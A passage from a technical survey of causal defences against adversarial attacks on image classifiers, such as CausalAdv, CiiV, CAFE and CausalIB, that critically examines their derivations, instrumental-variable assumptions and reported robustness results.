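$$\min_\theta \; d\big(P(Y \mid X),\, P_\theta(Y \mid \tilde X)\big) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_s\, d\big(P(Y \mid X, s),\, P_\theta(Y \mid \tilde X, s)\big),$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two distributions. The first term aligns the relation between image and label, the second aligns the same relation for each style, and $\lambda$ sets the balance.

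Nobody can write these distributions down as formulas, so Zhang and colleagues compare each with the network's own predictions $Q_\theta$. They take $d$ to be the total variation distance, which is half the summed absolute differences between the probabilities, and use the bound

$$d\big(P(Y \mid X), P_\theta(Y \mid \tilde X)\big) \le d\big(P_\theta(Y \mid \tilde X), Q_\theta(Y \mid \tilde X)\big) + d\big(P(Y \mid X), Q_\theta(Y \mid X)\big).$$

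This is the triangle inequality if $X$ and $\tilde X$ stand for the same pixel values. For a picture and its perturbed version, the right-hand side must also include the distance between $Q_\theta(Y \mid X)$ and $Q_\theta(Y \mid \tilde X)$. TRADES penalises this kind of difference.

Pinsker's inequality then bounds each distance by $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. Zhang and colleagues drop the square root and minimise the KL divergence directly, reasoning that the two differ little unless the divergence is very large. The result is no longer an upper bound when the divergence is below one half. Keeping the square roots lowered accuracy under PGD from 54.44% to 52.98% for one version of the method and from 54.55% to 54.12% for the other.

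Fitting predictions to known labels by KL divergence amounts to minimising the cross-entropy CE, the usual classification loss. The first alignment therefore becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}(h(X + E_{\text{adv}}), Y) + \gamma\, \mathrm{CE}(h(X), Y)\big],$$

with $\gamma$ as the weight on clean images. For the second alignment, CausalAdv adds a style head $g$, a small extra classifier that shares the main classifier's representation but predicts the label from an estimated style $\hat s$. The same steps give

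$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}(g(\hat s(X + E_{\text{adv}})), Y) + \beta\, \mathrm{CE}(g(\hat s(X)), Y)\big].$$

### Style as whatever the classifier leaves unread

The number of possible styles is infinite, so Zhang and colleagues assume that the style of an image follows a normal distribution around a mean $\mu(X)$, with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. If the style head is linear, with a weight vector $w_i$ for each class $i$, they can bound its average loss without drawing any samples. The bound is the cross-entropy for the probabilities

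$$P(Y = i) = \frac{e^{w_i^\top \mu(X)}}{\sum_j e^{\,w_j^\top \mu(X) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\|w_j - w_i\|^2}}.$$

This is the usual conversion of scores into probabilities, except that $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\|w_j - w_i\|^2$ is added to the score of each rival class $j$. If two classes have weight vectors 2 apart and $\sigma = 1$, the added term is 2, so a correct class whose original score is 2 points higher gets a probability of 50% instead of 88%. Training therefore pushes the style head towards larger margins and penalises weight vectors that are far apart.

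The mean $\mu(X)$ comes from the representation $r(X)$. The main classifier computes its class scores as $W_c\, r(X)$, and CausalAdv treats these scores as the content. It sets the mean style to $W_s\, r(X)$, with $W_s$ chosen so that

$$W_s M W_c^\top = 0,$$

where $M$ is the covariance matrix of the representation. If $M$ is the identity matrix, the style lies in the orthogonal complement of the classifier's weights. For example, if the classifier reads only the sum of two numbers in the representation, the style is their difference. The condition makes content and style uncorrelated, which implies that they are independent if the representation is normally distributed.

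Style in this sense is the part of the representation that does not affect the class scores, and nothing connects it to backgrounds or lighting. CausalAdv receives only images and their class labels, with no record of environments or of interventions on style. ResNet-18, one of the networks tested, represents each image with 512 numbers. With ten class scores, that leaves at least 502 dimensions that could count as style.

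Ness, Marijan and Bose (2023) found in *Measuring the Effect of Causal Disentanglement on the Adversarial Robustness* that CausalAdv's style signal contains very little information about the image. They retrained CausalAdv and three other causal defences, then trained decoders to rebuild each image from the style signal alone. On CIFAR-10, CausalAdv's style signal reduced the decoder's error by only about 1.5% compared with an uninformative input, while the other three reduced it by 38.5% to 50.7%. They measured the signal before CausalAdv adds its noise, so the noise does not explain the result. The signal could still carry some information about the label, but it can hardly describe a background such as a meadow.

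Content and style were nearly independent. On CIFAR-10, their measured dependence was about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. But a signal with almost no information in it will be nearly independent of anything, and Ness and colleagues mention earlier work that treats an uninformative style signal as a failure for this reason.

### A head that learns the style association

The style losses fall when the style head predicts the label correctly, on both clean and attacked images. CausalAdv therefore trains the association between style and label to persist under attack and does not remove it. *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2022) describes the method as one that "removes spurious correlations", but removal would need a loss with the opposite sign, as with the adversarial classifier that hides a digit's colour. Zhang and colleagues leave the choice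 between using and eliminating the correlation to future work.

If the style signal did contain the grass behind a cow, the style head would learn to predict "cow" from grass. Training would make this rule harder to disturb with small perturbations, but it would not make a cow on a beach easier to recognise.

The two requirements for the style signal also conflict. If the class scores identify the label almost perfectly, a signal independent of those scores contains almost no information about the label, yet the style head has to predict the label from it. The derivation requires $P(Y \mid X, s)$, which depends on both the image and the style, but the style head receives only the estimated style.

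Each training step begins with ten iterations of PGD, as in ordinary adversarial training. The network then computes representations of the clean and perturbed images, each of the two heads predicts the label from its own part of the representation, and the weighted sum of the losses is used to update all the parameters. With $\lambda = 0$ and $\gamma = 0$, only the first loss remains, which is the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. CausalAdv-M adds the style losses to their method.

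CausalAdv-T is based on TRADES. It replaces the true label in the first loss with the network's prediction on the clean image and keeps the second loss. Without the style losses, this is essentially the TRADES objective. *CausAdv* (2024), which presents a different defence with a similar name, accordingly classifies CausalAdv as a variant of adversarial training.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The fairest comparison is between each version of CausalAdv and the same method without the style losses. Zhang and colleagues report this comparison for ResNet-18 and the larger WRN-34-10, both with a budget of 8/255. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The figures for clean images and 20-step PGD come from each network's best checkpoint, the version saved when its robustness was highest during training.

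| Method | ResNet-18: clean | ResNet-18: PGD | WRN-34-10: clean | WRN-34-10: PGD | WRN-34-10: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.56 | 51.92 | 86.63 | 53.65 | 49.58 |
| CausalAdv-M | 80.42 | 54.44 | 85.24 | 55.17 | 51.56 |
| TRADES | 81.39 | 53.64 | 84.32 | 56.69 | 52.46 |
| CausalAdv-T | 81.22 | 54.55 | 84.19 | 57.36 | 54.09 |

On ResNet-18, the style losses raise accuracy under PGD by 2.5 points over adversarial training but lower accuracy on clean images by 3.1. Over TRADES, the gain is 0.9 points and clean accuracy barely changes. The AutoAttack results deserve the most weight because AutoAttack is a more reliable test of robustness. Under it, the gains are 2.0 points over adversarial training and 1.6 over TRADES. The choice of base method matters more than the style losses under AutoAttack, since TRADES alone beats CausalAdv-M. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset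 with 100 classes, accuracy under PGD rose from 25.15% to 27.62% over adversarial training and from 27.91% to 28.57% over TRADES.

CausalAdv-M does not depend on a precise value of $\lambda$. On ResNet-18, five values from 0.2 to 2.0 gave between 53.16% and 54.44% accuracy under PGD, all above adversarial training. The main reported result is the best of the five, so choosing the best value may account for part of the 2.5-point lead. CausalAdv-T is more sensitive to $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 2.0$, it scored 52.07% under PGD and 74.42% on clean images, both worse than TRADES.

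Zhang and colleagues built an adaptive attack, one that targets the particular defence, by adding CausalAdv's own losses to the quantity that PGD maximises. At the end of training, ResNet-18's accuracy was 51.68% under this attack and 51.82% under ordinary PGD. They conclude that the method is "genuinely robust". The test does not fully support this conclusion, because the style head does not take part in the final prediction. An attacker who also tries to fool it wastes part of the budget, so this attack was unlikely to do much better than ordinary PGD.

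Running PGD for 100 steps instead of 20 lowered accuracy further, to 48.05%. Zhang and colleagues give the 100-step figure only for CausalAdv-M, so we can't tell how much of its lead over adversarial training remains. They also checked for gradient obfuscation, in which a defence merely makes gradients useless to the attacker, and found none of the usual signs. Single-step FGSM lowered accuracy less than PGD did, and black-box attacks left it at about 84%. Together with the AutoAttack results, these checks make it fairly likely that the gain is real, though small.

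### A causal effect or an extra regularised head?

Even if CausalAdv's gain is real, it does not confirm the explanation given for it. The style losses add a second classifier with built-in noise, which could improve the shared representation regardless of what the classifier's input represents. Several of the results are consistent with this simpler explanation.

CausalAdv-M reduces robust overfitting, the tendency of robust accuracy on test images to decline late in training. Between the best checkpoint and the last, ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD fell from 51.92% to 46.38% with adversarial training, but only from 54.44% to 51.82% with CausalAdv-M. The lead of CausalAdv-M is more than twice as large at the end of training as at the best checkpoint. One would expect a regulariser to reduce overfitting.

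The form of the style head also affects the score. With a linear head, which the derivation covers, CausalAdv-M scored 53.36% under PGD on ResNet-18, a gain of 1.4 points. The 54.44% in the table was obtained by replacing the linear head with a small neural network, for which the formula with the head starts does not hold. So more than a third of the total gain comes from a component that the derivation does not cover.

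Methods without a causal graph can reach similar accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, hypersphere embedding, a variant of adversarial training that changes how the network normalises its features, scored 53.74% under AutoAttack, 0.35 points below CausalAdv-T.

To support their account, Zhang and colleagues also sorted test images by how much the attack changed the predicted probabilities. They found that CausalAdv-M's advantage over adversarial training was on images where the change was large. But those are the images that attacks most easily push into the wrong class, so almost any improvement in robustness would show up there.

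Ness and colleagues report broader evidence for the causal account. They trained four causal defences on three datasets, and among the twelve resulting networks, those with more independent content and style signals lost less accuracy under attack, with a correlation of 0.82. The pattern is hard to interpret because the defences differ in other ways. CaaM, which separated the two signals least, averaged only 4.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 across seven attacks, against 45.4% for CausalAdv, but CaaM does not train on perturbed images. CAMA, which separated them most, lost few points partly because its accuracy on clean images was only 35.1%. The study also does not compare the defences with ordinary adversarial training.

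The most informative ablation would keep the extra head, its noise and the weight $\lambda$, and change only the head's input, for example by replacing the style signal with a random projection of the representation of the same size. If the gain stayed the same, separating content from style would have contributed nothing to it. If the gain shrank, the orthogonal directions would matter, though not necessarily because they contain style.

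A second ablation could reverse the gradient from the style head, so that training removes information about the label from the style signal. If reliance on style causes the vulnerability, removing this information should improve robustness at least as much as CausalAdv does. With images whose style is known, such as coloured digits, researchers could also check whether the signal contains the colour and whether pixel robustness improves as the network relies less on colour.

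## Instrumental variables: two defences against unseen confounders

CausalAdv's causal graph leaves out the confounder that makes cows and grass appear together. Two other defences, CiiV and CAFE, are based on the idea that confounders make a network learn spurious features, which an attacker then alters. Nobody can list every confounder in a photograph, so both defences use instrumental variables, a technique that economists developed for confounders they cannot observe.

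### Estimating an effect without seeing the confounder

*Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network* (Kim, Lee and Ro, 2023), which introduced CAFE, illustrates the technique with a 1993 study by the economist David Card. People with more schooling earn more, but ability and family background could raise both. Card therefore looked at how close people lived to a college. Living near one makes a longer education more likely and, by assumption, affects earnings in no other way. Any link between living near a college and earnings must then come from schooling. Nearness to a college is the instrumental variable, or instrument.

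Tang, Tao and Zhang (2021), in *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention*, the paper that introduced CiiV, explain the calculation with a linear model. Let $C$ be the unseen confounder, $R$ the instrument and $H$ everything else that affects $X$:

$$X = w_{cx} C + w_{rx} R + H, \qquad Y = w_{xy} X + w_{cy} C.$$

The aim is to find $w_{xy}$, the causal effect of $X$ on $Y$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $C$, $R$ and $H$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, that $X = C + R + H$, and that $Y = 0.5X + C$. The true effect is 0.5. Ordinary regression of $Y$ on $X$ gives $(0.5 \times 3 + 1)/3 = 0.83$, because $C$ raises both. The instrument gives the right answer without any measurement of $C$:

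$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R, Y)}{\mathrm{Cov}(R, X)} = \frac{0.5}{1} = 0.5.$$

This works only if the instrument is independent of the confounder and affects $Y$ only through $X$. If $R$ had a correlation of 0.2 with $C$, the estimate would be 0.67. If $R$ instead raised $Y$ directly by 0.25 per unit, the estimate would be 0.75. Usually neither violation can be detected from the data alone, so justifying an instrument depends on knowing where it came from.

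### CiiV: random masks as the instrument

Tang and colleagues imagine a set of handwritten digits in which most images of "1" have horizontal stripes. A network trained on them will use the stripes, and an attacker can turn the stripes vertical far more easily than redraw the digit. They conjecture that people avoid this because the retina samples a scene densely at the centre of gaze and sparsely towards the edge, and because the eyes keep moving. Each glance intervenes on the image, and a fragile pattern looks different from one glance to the next.

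CiiV, short for "causal intervention by instrumental variable", imitates this with random masks. For each image it uses nine centres of gaze. A mask $r$ keeps the pixel at distance $d$ from its centre if

$$g(d) + u > 0.9,$$

where $g$ decreases with distance and $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. CiiV also varies the exposure of the image $x$, so that the network receives

$$x_r = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} r \odot \mathrm{ReLU}(x + \varepsilon_i).$$

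The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and each $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise. For CIFAR-10, $N$ is 3 and the noise lies between $-0.9$ and $0.9$, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

In the linear example, dividing by the instrument's effect on $X$ isolates the causal effect. A neural network has no single coefficient to divide by, so Tang and colleagues add an assumption. If $\alpha_r$ is the share of the image that a mask leaves visible, the causal effect should grow in proportion to it:

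$$\text{effect}(x_r) \approx \alpha_r \cdot \text{effect}(x).$$

A causal feature should then respond to masking in a regular way, while a fragile local pattern should change erratically. Training minimises the usual classification loss on the masked images plus a penalty on features that break the proportionality. Another version of the paper drops the area and asks for the same features under every mask. With $h(x, r)$ for the features and $T$ for the number of masks, its penalty is

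$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_r \Big\| h(x, r) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{r'} h(x, r') \Big\|_1 .$$

Proportionality is a strong assumption for photographs, because a mask over the cow's head removes more evidence than a mask of the same area over its flank.

### Are the masks a valid instrument?

The masks meet the first condition because a random number generator produces them independently of everything in the picture. For the second, Tang and colleagues assume in an appendix that causal features are global structures that change consistently from mask to mask, while attackers exploit local patterns that a mask breaks up.

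That assumption separates large features from small ones, not causal features from spurious ones. CiiV should suppress the fine hair of a cow's coat because it is local, even though it belongs to the cow, and should keep a meadow, which is spurious but large. Tang and colleagues accept that their method leaves large confounders alone. They note that a keyboard often appears next to a monitor, but that an attacker with a small budget can't create or erase a keyboard. CiiV is therefore aimed at non-robust features, and the theory gives no reason to expect better recognition of a cow on a beach.

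The choice of $Y$ is also a problem. In Card's study, the instrument changes people's schooling, which in turn changes their earnings. In CiiV, masking a photograph cannot change its true label, because the label was fixed beforehand. If $Y$ is the true label, its covariance with the mask is therefore zero, and the formula in the linear example would give the image no effect on the label. Tang and colleagues instead define $Y$ as the network's prediction, but then there is no confounding to remove, because the network computes its prediction from the pixels alone and anything else can influence it only through the image. For the mask to be a genuine instrument, it would have to be applied to each picture before the annotators saw it.

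In practice, CiiV is a form of data augmentation with a consistency penalty, and Tang and colleagues describe it in nearly those terms in their conclusion. Von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorem on augmented images therefore explains it better than the theory of instruments does. In that theorem, content is whatever the augmentations leave unchanged, and CiiV's augmentations are masks and noise.

The masks change very little. With the default $g$ and an image of 32 by 32 pixels, a mask centred on the image keeps every pixel within 9 pixels of the centre and about 80% of those at the corners. A mask centred near one corner still keeps about 73% of the pixels at the opposite corner. Tang and colleagues also tried $g(d) = 5/\sqrt{d}$, which exceeds 0.9 for every distance up to 30. If they printed that formula correctly, five of the nine masks drop almost no pixels, and the other four drop only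 a few near the far corner. Accuracy under AutoAttack was still 41.05%, compared with 43.23% for the default, so hardly any of CiiV's measured robustness can come from the masks.

The exposure noise is much stronger. If CiiV draws it separately for each pixel, as Tang and colleagues' description of averaging as smoothing suggests, a mid-grey pixel varies with a standard deviation of about 0.27. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 moves the expected value of that pixel by about 0.02. Tang and colleagues compare CiiV with randomised smoothing, an older defence that adds normally distributed noise to the image and makes no causal claim. They set the standard deviation of that noise to 0.25, so the two defences distort the image to almost the same degree.

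Tang and colleagues' evidence for the causal account comes from a toy dataset of 12,000 images of triangles, squares and circles. Each image also contains small coloured blocks, and each block has an 80% chance of being the colour associated with the shape. Their attacks on an ordinary network mostly recoloured the blocks, while their attacks on CiiV changed the shapes. This suggests that CiiV relies less on colour, at least in the examples they show. But the attacks could recolour a block completely because their budget was 128/255, sixteen times the usual 8/255. At the usual budget, an attacker could not turn a bright red block green or recolour a digit in Coloured MNIST.

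### CiiV under attack

The table gives Tang and colleagues' results for ResNet-18, in per cent. AutoAttack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, its usual budget. A second test, on CIFAR-10, used a total budget of 0.5, as in Ilyas and colleagues' experiment.

| Defence | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: AutoAttack, 8/255 | CIFAR-10: AutoAttack, total of 0.5 | mini-ImageNet: clean | mini-ImageNet: AutoAttack, 8/255 |
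|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | 83.44 | 40.10 | 75.02 | 52.15 | 6.93 |
| CiiV | 86.89 | 43.23 | 82.48 | 49.18 | 8.73 |
| Adversarial training (PGD) | 83.94 | 43.18 | 55.46 | 49.79 | 13.52 |
| CiiV + adversarial training | 81.35 | 54.21 | 78.97 | 42.85 | 19.30 |

On CIFAR-10, CiiV matches adversarial training without training on any attacked images, and it is more accurate on clean images. On CIFAR-100, it scores 23.05% under AutoAttack, against 20.04% for adversarial training. But on mini-ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 100 classes that Tang and colleagues scaled to 64 by 64 pixels, adversarial training is ahead by almost 5 points, and CiiV's clean accuracy is 22 points below that of an undefended network. Combining CiiV with RandAugment, a standard set of random image alterations, raised its mini-ImageNet score to 18.87%, still without adversarial examples.

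These scores are only as reliable as the attack used to measure them, and CiiV's randomness makes that attack hard to trust. The masks and the exposure noise are both random, and one version of the paper recommends using as few as one mask at prediction time. The same picture can then get different answers on different passes, which can mislead gradient-based attacks.

The second AutoAttack column looks suspicious for this reason. An optimised attack lowered CiiV's accuracy by only 4.4 points, while adversarial training lost 28.5. Randomised smoothing had a similarly small loss of 8.4 points. CiiV's score also depends on how much noise is left after averaging. The table shows what happened on CIFAR-10 when Tang and colleagues changed the number of noise draws, $N$. Its second column is calculated from their formula, again assuming separate noise for each pixel.

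| Draws averaged | Noise on a mid-grey pixel | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack, 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 82.44 | 57.25 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 85.84 | 48.36 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 86.89 | 43.23 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 87.71 | 40.14 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 88.29 | 37.87 |

Tang and colleagues argue that fewer draws suppress more confounding patterns. Their account may be partly right, since a network trained on very noisy pictures can't rely on faint detail. But noisier gradients would produce the same trend even if the network were no more robust. Averaging the attacker's gradient over many masks and noise draws before each step would separate the two explanations.

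The evaluation behind these figures does not include an attack that averages over the randomness. Tang and colleagues did work through a published list of sanity checks, and the results are reassuring about some failures. Iterative attacks did more damage than single-step ones, PGD drove accuracy to zero once its budget was large enough, and running PGD for more than 100 steps brought no further decline. Random noise and other gradient-free attacks did little harm. In another version of the paper, they add that attacks built to overcome obfuscated gradients hurt randomised smoothing much more than CiiV, which counts in CiiV's favour.

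That other version also says that the sampling layer is differentiable and so cannot obscure gradients. The layer divides each value by its own size, and treats the size as a constant when it computes gradients. If it divides pixel by pixel, every positive value becomes 1 and every negative value becomes 0. The true gradient of this step is zero almost everywhere, and the attacker receives a substitute gradient, which can work well but is not guaranteed to.

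An ablation on CIFAR-100 separates the effect of the penalty from that of the augmentation. Training on masked and noisy images without the penalty gave 18.32% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the full method gave 23.05%. The penalty therefore added 4.73 percentage points, though most of the accuracy came from the augmentation.

Hua, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, retrained CiiV to compare it with their own method and got lower scores. On CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, CiiV scored 26.33% with AlexNet (an early, small image network), 33.14% with ResNet-34 and 34.20% with WRN-34-10, for which Tang and colleagues had reported 38.24%. Part of the gap may come from different settings. The retrained network was 92.05% accurate on clean images, against 87.25% in the original, and the table of noise draws shows that higher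 clean accuracy tends to go with a lower score under attack. Researchers with a rival method also have less reason to tune CiiV carefully.

### CAFE: a game between two estimators

CAFE, named after the "causal features" it tries to find, starts from a network that has already been through adversarial training. Let $F$ be the network's features for a clean image, taken at the last convolutional layer, and $F_{\text{adv}}$ its features for the attacked version. Kim and colleagues take the difference as their instrument:

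$$Z = F_{\text{adv}} - F.$$

The attacked features $F_{\text{adv}}$ correspond to schooling, and the features that would lead to the right answer correspond to earnings. The paper proposes rival explanations of adversarial examples as the unseen confounders, such as excessive linearity, statistical fluctuations and non-robust features. This is an odd choice, because a theory about why networks fail isn't a variable that could cause both the features and the label.

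The game comes from a modern form of instrumental-variable estimation. If an estimator $h$ has found the true effect of a treatment $T$ on an outcome $Y$, its errors should be unrelated to the instrument, and therefore to any function $g$ of the instrument. An opponent can look for a function that exposes a remaining relation:

$$\min_h \max_g \; \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - h(T)) \cdot g(Z)\big].$$

In the linear example, with $h(X) = bX$ and $g(R) = R$, the expected product is $0.5 - b$, which is zero only when $b$ equals the true effect, $0.5$. Ordinary regression gives $b = 0.83$, so the expected product is $-0.33$, which the opponent would detect.

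CAFE changes this game in two ways. First, the right features are unknown, so Kim and colleagues use the label instead. They pass the estimated features through the rest of the network and check the probability of the correct class. Second, they let the opponent supply the estimator's input. The opponent $g$, a small network, turns $Z$ into a worse change $g(Z)$, which they call a counterfactual. The estimator $h$, another small network, is trained to turn $g(Z)$ into a change that restores the right answer.

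Write $p_g$ for the probability of the correct class when the features are $F + g(Z)$, and $p_h$ for the probability when they are $F + h(g(Z))$. The objective is then

$$\min_h \max_g \; \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_h \cdot \log p_g\big] - \big\|\mathbb{E}[Z - g(Z)]\big\|^2 .$$

The last term keeps the opponent's changes close, on average, to those of real attacks. The paper's formula has a minus sign on the first term, which would reward $h$ for wrong answers. The sign shown here matches the roles that Kim and colleagues describe.

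Suppose $p_g$ is 0.1 and $p_h$ is 0.5. The product of their logarithms is 1.6. If the opponent lowers $p_g$ to 0.01 while $p_h$ stays the same, the product rises to 3.2. If the estimator then raises $p_h$ to 0.9, the product falls to about 0.5. The opponent controls a feature vector inside the network, but not the pixels or the choice of environment.

### Does the attack qualify as an instrument?

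Kim and colleagues test the conditions on three network architectures and three datasets. They list three requirements, adding that the instrument must have some effect on the treatment. CAFE easily meets that requirement because $F_{\text{adv}}$ is the sum of $F$ and $Z$. They measure a correlation of 0.7 to 0.9 between $Z$ and $F_{\text{adv}}$.

To show that $Z$ does not affect the outcome directly, they fed $Z$ alone into the rest of the network. Accuracy was 0.0% in all nine cases, and they concluded that $Z$ carries no useful information without the clean features. But an uninformative input should give about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so 0.0% indicates that $Z$ carries strong information about which class to avoid.

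This is expected, because the attacker uses the label to choose the perturbation, but it also undermines independence. The attack depends on the image too, so anything in the image that confounds the features can also influence $Z$. Kim and colleagues defend independence by pointing out that adversarially trained networks keep some accuracy under attack, for example 46.5% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. That accuracy is weak evidence that $Z$ is independent of the confounders.

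The leak also offers a simpler explanation of what the estimator learns. Kim and colleagues found that $F + h(Z)$ leads to the right class far more often than $F + Z$, even under an attack that $h$ was not trained on. But if $Z$ always points away from the correct class, $h$ can succeed by pointing the other way, without learning anything about cows.

### Feeding the features back into training

The estimator cannot serve as a defence by itself, because computing $Z$ requires the clean image, and a deployed network receives only what the attacker sends. CAFE therefore uses the estimator during training.

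1. PGD perturbs the training image, and subtracting the clean features from the attacked ones gives $Z$.
2. The estimator produces the corrected features $F + h(Z)$.
3. A search over small pixel changes, within the attacker's own budget, finds a version of the clean image on which the network's prediction comes closest to the one for the corrected features. Kim and colleagues call this version the causal inversion, $x_{\text{causal}}$. It keeps the target within the range of features that some real input can produce.
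4. The network's parameters change to reduce the sum of an ordinary defence loss and a consistency term.

The whole training objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L_{\text{defence}} + \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{\text{causal}}) \,\|\, p_\theta(x + \delta)\big)\Big].$$

The adversary in this outer game changes the pixels, as in adversarial training. The consistency term resembles the one in TRADES, but CAFE replaces the clean image with one altered to favour the right answer. This probably makes the target more confident and more often correct.

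Kim and colleagues added CAFE to five existing defences: adversarial training; TRADES; MART, which gives extra weight to misclassified examples; AWP, which perturbs the network's weights as well as the images; and HELP, which is designed to avoid decision boundaries that lie further from the data than necessary. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, without and then with CAFE.

| Base defence | ResNet-18: clean | ResNet-18: AutoAttack | WRN-34-10: AutoAttack |
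|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 82.0 / 82.6 | 43.0 / 46.2 | 45.6 / 49.5 |
| TRADES | 83.0 / 80.7 | 46.1 / 46.7 | 49.0 / 50.1 |
| MART | 83.5 / 82.1 | 45.5 / 46.2 | 48.0 / 49.3 |
| AWP | 81.2 / 81.5 | 46.9 / 47.8 | 50.1 / 51.1 |
| HELP | 80.5 / 80.6 | 47.4 / 48.5 | 50.3 / 51.3 |

CAFE improved accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.6 to 3.9 points in all 45 comparisons, across three architectures and three datasets. These figures are easier to trust than CiiV's because CAFE changes only the training. The finished network has no random layers, so AutoAttack is a suitable test for it.

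CAFE's gains are largest over plain adversarial training and shrink to about a point over stronger baselines. With ResNet-18, AWP and HELP without CAFE both score higher than adversarial training with CAFE. Adding CAFE to TRADES gains 0.6 points under attack but loses 2.3 on clean images. Changing the weight on TRADES's consistency term might have produced the same trade-off.

It is unclear whether the estimator produces the gain. A fair control would keep the consistency term but build its reference image without $h$, by perturbing the clean image directly towards its label within the same budget. If the gain remained, it would be due to a better target for the consistency term rather than to the instrument.

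### Noise as an instrument: the causal information bottleneck

Hua and colleagues combine CiiV's idea with the information bottleneck, a method that limits how much a representation retains about the image while keeping what predicts the label. Their defence, CausalIB, represents each image as a normal distribution over features and draws samples from it. *CausalDiff* (2024) uses the name "causal information bottleneck" for a different objective, which separates two hidden variables in a model of how images arise.

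CausalIB's instrument is the normally distributed noise that separates one sample of the features from another. Hua and colleagues argue that noise they add themselves is independent of style and affects the prediction only through the features. For a sample with noise $r_i$, they estimate the effect of the features as

$$w_i = \frac{Y(x_{r_i}) - Y(x)}{r_i},$$

where $Y(x)$ is the output without the noise. The loss adds a penalty on the differences between these estimates:

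$$L = -I(Z; Y) + \alpha\, I(Z; X) + \beta \sum_{i \ne j} \| w_i - w_j \| .$$

In this formula $Z$ is the representation and $I$ stands for mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another.

In the linear model, style contributes the same amount to both outputs, so the subtraction removes it. But in a trained network, $Y$ is again the prediction, and $w_i$ is only the slope of the network's output along the direction of the noise. Requiring equal slopes makes the network closer to linear around each image. A classifier that used only the grass behind the cow could still meet this requirement.

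The smoother network resists attacks better. On the original black-and-white MNIST digits, with a budget of 50/255, the information bottleneck alone scored 38.98% under PGD, the slope penalty alone scored 16.88%, and the two combined scored 53.71%. On CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, CausalIB scored 28.7% under AutoAttack, compared with 18.60% for the bottleneck alone and 26.33% for CiiV. With WRN-34-10, its lead over CiiV was less than half a point. Under PGD, adversarial training scored 61.20%, compared with 35.89% for CausalIB. Hua and colleagues list this gap and the linear causal model among the shortcomings of their method.

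CausalIB raises the same doubt about randomness as CiiV. Hua and colleagues cite earlier work which found that bottleneck methods of this type can suffer from gradient obfuscation, and they offer four checks to show that theirs does not. Two of the four are the same comparison between FGSM and PGD. Another is that black-box attacks do less damage than attacks with full access to the network, but PGD left CausalIB with 35.89% accuracy with access to the network's gradients and 36.02% without it. Access to the gradients should help an attacker much more than that. Either the black-box attacks came from a nearly identical network, or the gradients of the noisy network were of little use to the attacker.

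Yan, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causal Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Defense*, extend the method to Tiny-ImageNet and to vision transformers, a newer type of image network. They also combine it with adversarial training, as the 2022 paper had suggested, and report that the method improves robustness whether or not the training set includes attacked images. They still use instrumental variables to separate robust features, which they link to the image's meaning, from non-robust ones, which they link to style.

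## CausalDiff: modelling how the image is produced

CiiV, CAFE and CausalIB train a network to predict the label directly from the image. A generative defence instead learns how an object and its circumstances produce an image, then labels a new image by finding the object that best accounts for it. Kilbertus and colleagues had proposed a check of this kind. CausalDiff also separates the causes of the image that determine the label from those that do not. Two earlier models introduced CausalDiff's main components.

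### Analysis by synthesis

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, trained ten generative networks, one for each handwritten digit. Each is a variational autoencoder, whose decoder $G_c$ turns a short list of numbers $z$, which might describe slant or thickness, into an image of digit $c$. To classify an image $x$, the method computes for every digit

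$$\ell_c(x) = \max_z \Big[ -\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\|G_c(z) - x\|_2^2 - D(z) \Big],$$

where $D(z)$ penalises unusual values of $z$. The digit with the highest score wins, apart from some small adjustments. A variational autoencoder also has an encoder that estimates $z$ from the image, but an attacker could fool it. At test time, Schott and colleagues therefore search for $z$ directly, trying 8,000 random values per digit and then improving the best one by gradient descent.

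A small change to the image can change these scores only slightly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the closest "3" the model can generate is at distance 2 from the image and the closest "8" is at distance 5, and ignore $D$. A perturbation of size 1 can at worst change these distances to 3 and 4, so the answer is still "3". To change the answer, an attacker needs a perturbation of at least 1.5, half the difference between the two distances. Schott and colleagues use a refined version of this argument to guarantee that perturbations of up to 0.69 on average do not change the answer, provided that the search finds the best $z$.

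The argument does not distinguish causal features from spurious ones. A generative model of cow photographs would also learn to draw the grass, so a cow on a beach might fit the model poorly.

The table shows percentage accuracy on MNIST under the worst of many attacks for each image. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, and an attack may make a total change of up to 1.5, change every pixel by up to 0.3, or change up to 12 pixels by any amount.

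| Model | Clean | Total of 1.5 | 0.3 per pixel | 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1 | 8 | 0 | 19 |
| Ordinary network, rounded pixels | 98.5 | 3 | 64 | 38 |
| Adversarial training | 98.8 | 35 | 88 | 0 |
| Analysis by synthesis | 99.0 | 80 | 8 | 78 |
| Analysis by synthesis, rounded pixels | 99.0 | 39 | 77 | 82 |

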